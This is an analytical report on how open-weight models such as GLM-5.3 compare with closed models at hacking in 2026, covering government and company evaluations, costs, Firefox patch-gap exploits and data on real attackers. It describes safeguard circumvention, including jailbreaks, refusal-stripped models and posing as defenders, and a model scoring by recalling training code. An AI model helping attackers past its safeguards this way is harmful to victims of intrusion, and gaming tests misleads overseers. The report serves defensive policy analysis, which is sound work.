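AISI based its July 2026 estimate of 4 to 7 months on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as exploit writing, reverse engineering and cryptography. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with at least three years' experience, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt.

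At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But there were only eight expert tasks, so a moderate difference between two models at that level would be hard to detect.

The other kind of test used simulated networks, including The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the strongest models at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because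 an attacker directing the model could supply a better plan more easily than a missing exploit.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A full run on a range cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Opus, so the price of one Opus run would pay for about 70 V4-Pro runs. The extra runs are useful only if V4-Pro has some chance of finishing. These figures are based on advertised prices, so an attacker's costs could differ.

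Safeguards barely interfered with the open-weight models. AISI doesn't say whether the closed models' safeguards were on. Either way, on short tasks like these, GLM-5.2 gives an attacker similar results to Opus 4.6 for less than half the price, so refusals by Opus 4.6 offer little protection.

Two months before GLM-5.2 came out, the newest closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

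### Kimi K3 and the strongest US models

Also in July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, against the strongest closed models of the time. They found that on The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable US models step 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 earned 32.2% of the flags, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 bugs, while the US models averaged 20.

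The US models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled. K3 attempted all of the work even with its safeguards on. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the institutes say K3's hosting limited which tests they could run. If they used Moonshot's own service, any filters on it also let the attacks through.

Average steps can understate the gap for an attacker who needs to take over the whole network. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. By the break-even formula, a closed model that succeeds in 70% of unblocked runs would match K3's 10% if only about one run in seven went unblocked. But K3's rate is based on a single success. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the break-even rate could be anywhere from almost zero to above 60%.

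The institutes note that four publicly released closed models had already solved The Last Ones, but the testers switched off safeguards that the public versions have. AISI also tested Mythos 5 without such safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview

K3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking for only a few weeks before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without cyber safeguards, and Baptista and Chen give the company's results in a Reuters report. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was well behind at building attacks. In a timed test, it completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed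 181 and 247, so the closed model's lead grew from 76 tasks to 117.

Three organisations have reported overall ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3, but they counted attempts differently and compared it with different closed models.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Attempts behind the score | Closed model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | Results pooled from three rounds | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | About 61% | Best of three | Mythos Preview: 57.2%, from CAISI's July assessment |
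| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1% | One | Opus 4.8: 32.6% |

*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that the Japanese institute almost reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, far below GLM-5.2's 17.5%. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not have scored on them. The institute changed three settings that control how the testing software handles the model's reasoning, including whether earlier reasoning goes back to the model with each new message. GLM-5.3 then submitted work on every task and outscored GLM-5.2.

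An attacker can change such settings too, so a failed test is weak evidence that an open-weight model lacks a skill, as the institute notes. The institute did not retest Opus 4.8 with the new settings, so the comparison with that model may be a little unfair.

Even so, the difference from Opus 4.8 was large. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight bugs, meaning that it controlled what the program did next or ran code of its own choosing. Opus 4.8 did so on one bug and GLM-5.2 on none. The whole GLM-5.3 run cost an estimated $679, or about $85 for each of those eight bugs. Anthropic passes flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, so an attacker whose request for help building an exploit is flagged would probably do better with GLM-5.3, even if Opus 4.8 agrees to help.

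Anthropic's study, published in late September, compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 other tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Both differences could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero on the second test, so the ability is recent in both open-weight and closed models.

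The claim that GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits is well supported. Anthropic restricts its own hacking models and so has some interest in presenting an unrestricted rival as dangerous, but CAISI's results also support the claim. CAISI scored GLM-5.3 slightly higher than it scored Mythos Preview in July, although taking the best of three attempts may have raised GLM-5.3's score. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's September assessment as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

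There is less outside evidence for Anthropic's comparison of safeguards. The techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time never worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques and built Claude's safeguards, so it may have tested attacks that its classifiers already handled well. Still, FAR.AI's independent testing found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and other testers have found GLM-5.3 as willing to comply as Anthropic did. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, which an attacker would pay only once.

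Of the two models, members of the public could use only the one that builds a complete exploit in about one attempt in eight.

### Longer attacks and estimates of the lag

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once each and refused none of the 13, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. GLM-5.2 had completed no multi-stage scenario in Irregular's earlier tests. Irregular used GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, and since the model refused nothing, removing its refusals could not have improved the result.

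AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, and AsiaOne doesn't say which of Astra's safeguards were on. But the gap between three of 13 and nine of ten is too wide to be explained by chance alone.

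Irregular also found that models can score well on tests of finding flaws by recalling code from their training. It had planted flaws in open-source code, and GLM-5.3 often located them by remembering the original version. Recalled code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. They have seen closed models do this too, so it inflates scores for both open and closed models. The scores therefore overstate how much a model would help an attacker look for unknown flaws in unfamiliar software.

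CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the closed models by around four months, according to AsiaOne. Barry, of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months, using an index of hacking ability called the Cyber ECI.

GLM-5.3 was released in August, so a four-month lag would put it level with the closed models of April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while a lag of six or seven months would put it level with those of January or February. These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Mythos Preview as a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. If GLM-5.3's overall ability lies between that of February's closed models and that of Mythos Preview, a modest change in the mix of tests can move the estimate by two months.

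The lag also seems to be longer for longer tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks but nearly seven months behind on its ranges. GLM-5.3 roughly matches an April model at building exploits, but Pogorelec reports that the model's results in Irregular's scenarios followed a progression that began among closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months earlier. An attacker who wants one exploit therefore gives up less by using an open-weight model than one who wants an agent to run a whole intrusion.

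### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox

ExploitBench tests V8 without the rest of the browser. A real browser also has a sandbox, which is meant to contain an attacker who has taken over one part of the program. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the results of Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could attack complete browsers.

The experiment used the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a fix before the updated browser ships and try to work out what flaw it repairs, which used to take considerable expertise. For each Firefox release, Epoch gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public on the release date and up to 48 hours to build a malicious web page. The page had to read a file from the visitor's computer and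 send it to the attacker without the visitor doing anything beyond opening the page.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. In one attempt, it found a forthcoming fix for a memory bug and worked out how to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's protections still blocked access to the file. It then diagnosed crashes, abandoned approaches that failed and added further stages until the page worked. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), Epoch's longer report, calls the attacks "one-click exploits" because an attacker would still have to get someone to visit the page.

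The six successes were not entirely separate, because all the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the 27 October release. GLM-5.3 might need more time and money to attack later versions, because it would have to find a replacement.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, or about $17,000 per version. Some of that paid for preliminary tests and for building a realistic offline copy of the conditions at each release. A criminal attacking today's Firefox would not need the copy, but would still have to pay for some trial and error. The $1,000 is best understood as the price for somebody who already has a working set-up. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated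 hacker with limited resources, who would struggle to build that set-up alone but would find it much easier to buy or copy one.

No provider's safeguards interfered with the experiment, including those of Z.ai's own service. Using the developer's service was unusual, since CAISI, AISI and Irregular had all avoided it when they tested GLM models. Epoch described the work as a security exercise, and Ament and colleagues say that its actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's. A criminal could use the same description, so for this task an attacker would not need to edit the model or rent hardware for a private copy.

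GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, even though Epoch spent around another $100,000 on computing for similar attacks. The model can exploit V8 when V8 runs on its own, so much of the difficulty may lie in Chrome's other defences. Ament and colleagues consider the failure weak evidence that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model would fail too. The failure does show that a high ExploitBench score is not enough to predict success against Chrome, even though the benchmark's bugs come from that browser.

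Anthropic ran a similar test on closed models, in which Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, each of which gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. The Windows patches are harder to work from than Firefox's because Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code. Ament and colleagues have not tried open-weight models on patches without source code.

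GLM-5.3's score of 6 out of 6 on Firefox can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18. Anthropic counted individual patches, whereas Epoch counted releases and let the model pursue whichever fixes looked promising. The exploits also differed, since Anthropic required Mythos Preview to run its own code and Epoch required GLM-5.3 to steal a file. Anthropic says its public models can also build exploits from patches, but it tested them without the safeguards meant to block such work.

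### Where the closed lead survives refusals

Open-weight models are often good enough for finding flaws. The security company Semgrep tested how well AI tools detect a common website flaw that lets users open other people's records by changing a number or name in a request. SecureWorld reports that GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of roughly 39% and Anthropic's Claude Code 32% to 37%. A high F1 score requires finding most of the real flaws while raising few false alarms. Claude Code is a public product, so this is probably close to an as-served comparison. But the test covers only one kind of flaw, and defenders look for such flaws all the time, so the requests were unlikely to trigger safeguards. Z.ai's CyberGym results suggest that GLM-5.3 matches much stronger closed models at finding flaws. If so, refusing to look for ordinary flaws mainly inconveniences defenders.

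Building exploits is harder to judge. All three overall ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 are higher than the 40.7% that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5, so an attacker would have little reason to struggle with GPT-5.5's safeguards for this kind of task. Mythos 5 is still clearly better than GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's figures, Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, would have to comply about 70% of the time to be as useful as GLM-5.3, but its classifiers stopped all progress in Anthropic's own offensive tests. The safeguards therefore probably remove the lead in exploit building for ordinary users of Anthropic's models, unless those users can find a jailbreak that keeps working.

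The same may not be true of every provider. The public version of GPT-5.5 helped with many ExploitBench tasks in Lee and Brumley's tests, and FAR.AI found cheap jailbreaks for models from xAI and Google. A closed model that is stronger than GLM-5.3 but has weak safeguards would be the attacker's best choice. None of the evaluations from July to October could show whether one exists, because none ran the public versions of current closed models and a hosted copy of GLM-5.3 on the same exploit tasks, with the same budget and the same harmless-sounding description.

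Closed models are most useful to attackers on long attacks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and, with its cyber safeguards off, succeeded on AISI's harder Zero Energy range. No open-weight model has come close to either result in these tests. A closed model this far ahead would still be worth using if its provider blocked many of the runs, unless the attacker had to avoid detection. The 2025 espionage group used a closed agent for most of its work before Anthropic caught the group, but that model and its safeguards were older.

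An attacker could also use a closed model to plan the operation and do the steps that look like ordinary administration, and use GLM-5.3 to build the exploits.

Much criminal work needs neither a new exploit nor a fully automated intrusion. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. In one example, criminals would supervise teams of agents that break into networks and spread through them. People would do some of the planning that GLM-5.2 seems to do poorly. The argument is plausible, and it explains why a lead on the hardest benchmarks might matter less to criminals than to governments. But it is a forecast about people and models working together, and the benchmark runs can't confirm it because the models in them work alone.

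### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot may have deliberately made the next leading open-weight model worse at hacking. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models set that frontier, so an open-weight model could meet Moonshot's aim and still be better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

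Early figures suggest this may have happened. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents coding, 3D modelling and financial research as the model's main advances. Ament and colleagues read its benchmark data as a sign that K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacks like those on Firefox, which would fit the earlier evidence that hacking skill is hard to separate from coding skill. No independent hacking assessment of K3.1 Pro appears to be public yet.

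Government policy could also slow the spread of such models. In October China proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot made its announcement. Any such rules would come too late to stop the spread of GLM-5.3, because its weights are already public.

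## Which models attackers use

By the autumn of 2026, an attacker who wanted a single exploit could do well with GLM-5.3, while one who wanted an AI agent to run a long intrusion had more reason to use a closed model despite its safeguards. It is hard to tell whether real attackers choose this way, because much of the evidence comes from closed-model providers, who know far more about their own customers than about anyone else's. The most detailed data set covers attackers who were caught using Claude.

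### The accounts Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The researchers left out other accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack techniques that Meta used for CyberSecEval. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

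Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Few of them were therefore using Claude for long attacks across networks, where closed models have their largest lead. This may be partly because Claude was less capable for much of that year than it is now.

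Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. If the parts counted equally, someone with clear criminal intent who got working malware from Claude but had no known victim could score about 67, while multiplying the parts would give zero. Anthropic chose addition to notice such people early. It warns that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

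The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this. Claude also improved during the year, so the same person could have received more help and a higher risk score. But searches for user accounts on a victim's systems also rose by 8.9%, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. Attackers usually search for accounts after they have broken in, so some seem to have moved from preparing attacks to carrying them out with Claude's help.

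Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, partly because the scoring gives such techniques more weight. When the researchers took technical skill out of the score, skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with what remained, so it explains about 8% of the variation. Fairly unskilled people could evidently get substantial help. The attackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. They stood out because they had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out much of the attack.

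None of this shows how many attackers use open-weight models, because a person with a private copy has no account for Anthropic to ban. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI, 400 of them use Claude, and Anthropic catches half of those 400. It would have 200 accounts to study whether or not the other 600 attackers existed. The most careful attackers may also be the first to leave Claude, which would make those who remain less skilled than attackers in general.

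The data also ends three months before the release of GLM-5.2. Open-weight models were weaker agents before then, so attackers' use of Claude does not show what they would choose now. Four in five of the banned accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and open-weight models only later became good at the long tasks such agents carry out.

### Paying for a service or running a private copy

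An attacker has more than two options, because other companies also host open-weight models, and some host abliterated ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast episode with Florian Brand, links to two services that offer models with their refusals already removed.

| Option | Hacking ability | Refusals and filters | Who can see the requests | Cost and effort |
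|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Highest | Often strong, but uneven between companies | The provider | Pay per use; replace lost accounts |
| Hosted open-weight model | Lower, especially on long attacks | Few refusals; the host may filter | The host | Pay per use, often at a lower price |
| Hosted abliterated model | Usually similar to the original | Very few | The host | Pay per use |
| Private copy | Same as the version downloaded | Removable | Normally only the attacker | Buy or rent hardware and keep it running |

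An organised group could run a private copy of an open-weight model. Saxe, a security researcher, wrote in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 could run on eight H200s, a type of data-centre chip. This estimate is realistic because eight H200s have enough memory for the model's compressed weights.

But renting such a machine to avoid a host's logs can be expensive. Suppose it costs $25 an hour, or $600 a day. AISI estimated that a long GLM-5.2 run on one of its test ranges costs $46 at advertised prices. Renting the machine would be cheaper only for an attacker who needed more than 13 of these runs every day, assuming the machine could handle that many.

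A provider's logs of an attacker's requests can matter long after it bans the account, because they may contain the attacker's targets, methods and unfinished tools, which the provider can share with victims or the police. State groups have the most to lose from this. Illegally resold access gives attackers partial protection, because the provider sees their requests but connects them to somebody else's account.

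Forum discussions that Axios reported in June suggest that hackers wanted GLM-5.2 but had not all switched to copies modified to stop refusing requests. Some had persuaded the model to explain how to get around its limits, and others got its help by claiming to be protecting a company. The modified copies don't require such tricks, so these hackers were presumably using the original model, either hosted or on their own machines.

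Roye Bass, a ransomware analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that GLM-5.2 could also replace products that criminals buy from each other, including malicious chatbots, jailbreak prompts and stolen access keys. This would save them money and remove a supplier who might cheat them. But the forum posts show interest and some experimentation, and give little evidence of how many people completed an attack. Jason Baker, the consultant who described the forums, said that much of the AI-made malware found in real attacks was not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

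### The flaws disclosed in October 2026

A wave of serious software flaws and break-ins became public in October 2026. Scribner (2026) reports in *Black October* that security specialists used that name for the whole series, which included data leaks from schools and disruption to software developers' platforms. The most serious flaws were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose server language is known. These flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

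OpenAI's technology helped find the two PHP flaws, which people had missed for more than a decade. The company said that, to its knowledge, AI had found them before attackers did. Fixes came out on 21 October, and dozens of websites briefly went offline while their owners installed them. Scribner writes that many organisations reduced the risk in time and avoided massive harm.

The discovery is poor evidence about which models criminals use, because a closed-model company was helping people repair software. The number of flaws disclosed is also a poor measure of attacks, because it rises when defenders search harder, even if attackers do nothing new. But each disclosure gives attackers something to work from, and those who build an exploit quickly can use it on anyone who has not installed the fix.

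The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attack that the Israeli security company Dream observed on 25 October, four days after the fixes appeared. The attackers, whom Dream suspects of links to China, narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240. They took full control of 25 servers, three of them in a network affiliated with the US government. They did not copy their exploit from any public one.

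Dream found Claude Code on the attackers' infrastructure, along with an AI hacking platform set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. This looks like the mix of closed and open-weight models that a well-equipped attacker should prefer.

Claude Code can also run other companies' models, so its presence among the tools does not prove that the attackers used Claude. They could have used the DeepSeek and Kimi models through a hosted service or run their own copies. The recovered files also do not establish which model, if any, built the exploit. A skilled team might have built it without AI, though perhaps not in four days.

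Investigators identified these tools from files they recovered from the attackers' systems. Cisco Talos found its chat logs in a similar way. Such cases are especially useful because they can reveal private models as well as commercial ones, but they come from attackers who left evidence behind through carelessness or bad luck.

### Google's reports of autonomous attacks

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November by the company's threat intelligence group, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools, so its view is wider than that of a study of one provider's accounts. Mancini's article for The Hill, *Google* (2026), summarises its main warning that attackers now have AI systems that, without human help, watch for software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack.

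Epoch AI had shown with Firefox that GLM-5.3 could do this kind of work. Google's warning suggests that attackers are now using the technique outside tests. But Mancini does not say which models they used, so it is unclear from the article whether GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model enabled the attacks.

Google places the current threat at "Stage 5", meaning AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one person involved. People may therefore still choose the targets or direct the operation even when AI builds the exploit alone. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said the attacks rely on unfixed problems and greater speed, not groundbreaking methods. The same announcement promoted Google's AI defence products, so the company had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

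Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that state groups and criminals increasingly use frameworks in which several AI agents work together, which speeds up multi-stage attacks. Two months earlier, Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, described criminals and state-backed groups using AI to automate and expand their attacks. These reports support the view that AI is changing how attackers work, but they provide much less evidence that open-weight models are the main cause.

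### Saxe's argument for giving defenders access

Saxe thinks logging, more than refusals, kept attackers from making full use of closed models. Even an attacker who could replace banned accounts and get around a model's refusals would leave a record for investigators. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because attackers could train it to comply and run it privately. Saxe therefore considers its release more important to attackers than that of Mythos, a stronger model whose use Anthropic could monitor and restrict.

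The banned accounts and the Talos logs show that many attackers used closed models despite the risk. Saxe's claim could still be right about others, since anyone who was deterred would be missing from both sets of data. A stronger test would be whether capable attackers gave up closed models once GLM-5.2 was available. The firewall attackers still had Claude Code installed four months later, which is slight evidence against Saxe's claim, though it is unclear which model Claude Code was running.

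Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that most defenders should have access to the best closed models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before release. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so Saxe expects AI to help them less than it helps defenders.

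That last point leaves out unskilled attackers. Anthropic reported a weak link between technical skill and risk, which suggests that AI can help these attackers considerably. Defenders also have to get their fixes installed in time, and the firewall attackers needed only four days.

The PHP discovery still supports part of the argument, because OpenAI's technology found two very serious flaws, apparently before any attacker did, and people could start fixing them. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders also found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on a restricted basis. Vetted access can therefore produce such successes without giving everyone access, as long as enough defenders qualify and the safeguards on public models do not stop the rest from doing urgent work, as they did at Hugging Face.

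Uren (2026) drew a similar conclusion from GLM-5.2 in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The article connects the model's release with a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Uren reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking AI away from malicious users. Calling the debate moot was an overstatement in June, when the best closed models were well ahead of GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 has since caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits.

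Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Saxe admits this would give attackers more capable models to run privately, but thinks it would be worse for democracies to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers. The evidence on attackers' behaviour bears on only the first of these national security risks.

In June, Saxe called GLM-5.2 an emergency and predicted that attackers would probably reach new levels of automation within the year. In July, Saxe wrote that "the sky is not falling", because reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre mostly showed AI improving existing methods such as reconnaissance and deception. The two statements are compatible because the June statement was largely a forecast. Google's November warning about autonomous attacks fits that forecast, regardless of which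 models the attackers use.

### Lambert's claim that little had changed

In early October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued that people had exaggerated the danger of an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. GLM-5.3 had reached that level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence of major change. Lambert also suggested that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, attacks would have increased without a sudden jump in risk, and the world would have been "more or less fine."

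Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and quoted the warnings behind it. Anthropic had written in April that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. After GLM-5.3 appeared, Fasano and colleagues also warned that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they noted that defenders could benefit too.

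Tests by CAISI and Epoch AI support Anthropic's basic point about capability. But Lambert's claim was about harm, which can lag behind capability because criminals have to learn to use a new model, build tools around it and find victims.

A lack of known GLM-5.3 attacks is weak evidence that few have happened. If investigators could identify the model in only 5% of attacks that used a private copy, 20 such attacks would have a 36% chance of producing no identified case. But people would notice large-scale damage, such as failing banks or hospitals, even without knowing which model was responsible, so the absence of a disaster by late October counts against the most alarming short-term predictions.

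We can learn less from GLM-5.3's release about what an accidental release of Mythos Preview would have done in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. An accidental release in April would have taken away much of that head start. GLM-5.3 could therefore prove manageable even if an open Mythos would have done serious damage in April.

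At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult period of repairing software. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. A major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just been reported, but Lambert gave it limited weight because the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of large thefts.

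The October disclosures were a good reason to expect more disruption from AI, but they did not show that GLM-5.3 had caused it. OpenAI helped find the PHP flaws, and Dream's evidence from the firewall attack pointed to Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi. Lambert also used Epoch's Firefox exploit to illustrate how much more an attacker must do to turn a working exploit into actual harm. But getting victims to open a malicious page is routine for a criminal who already runs phishing campaigns.
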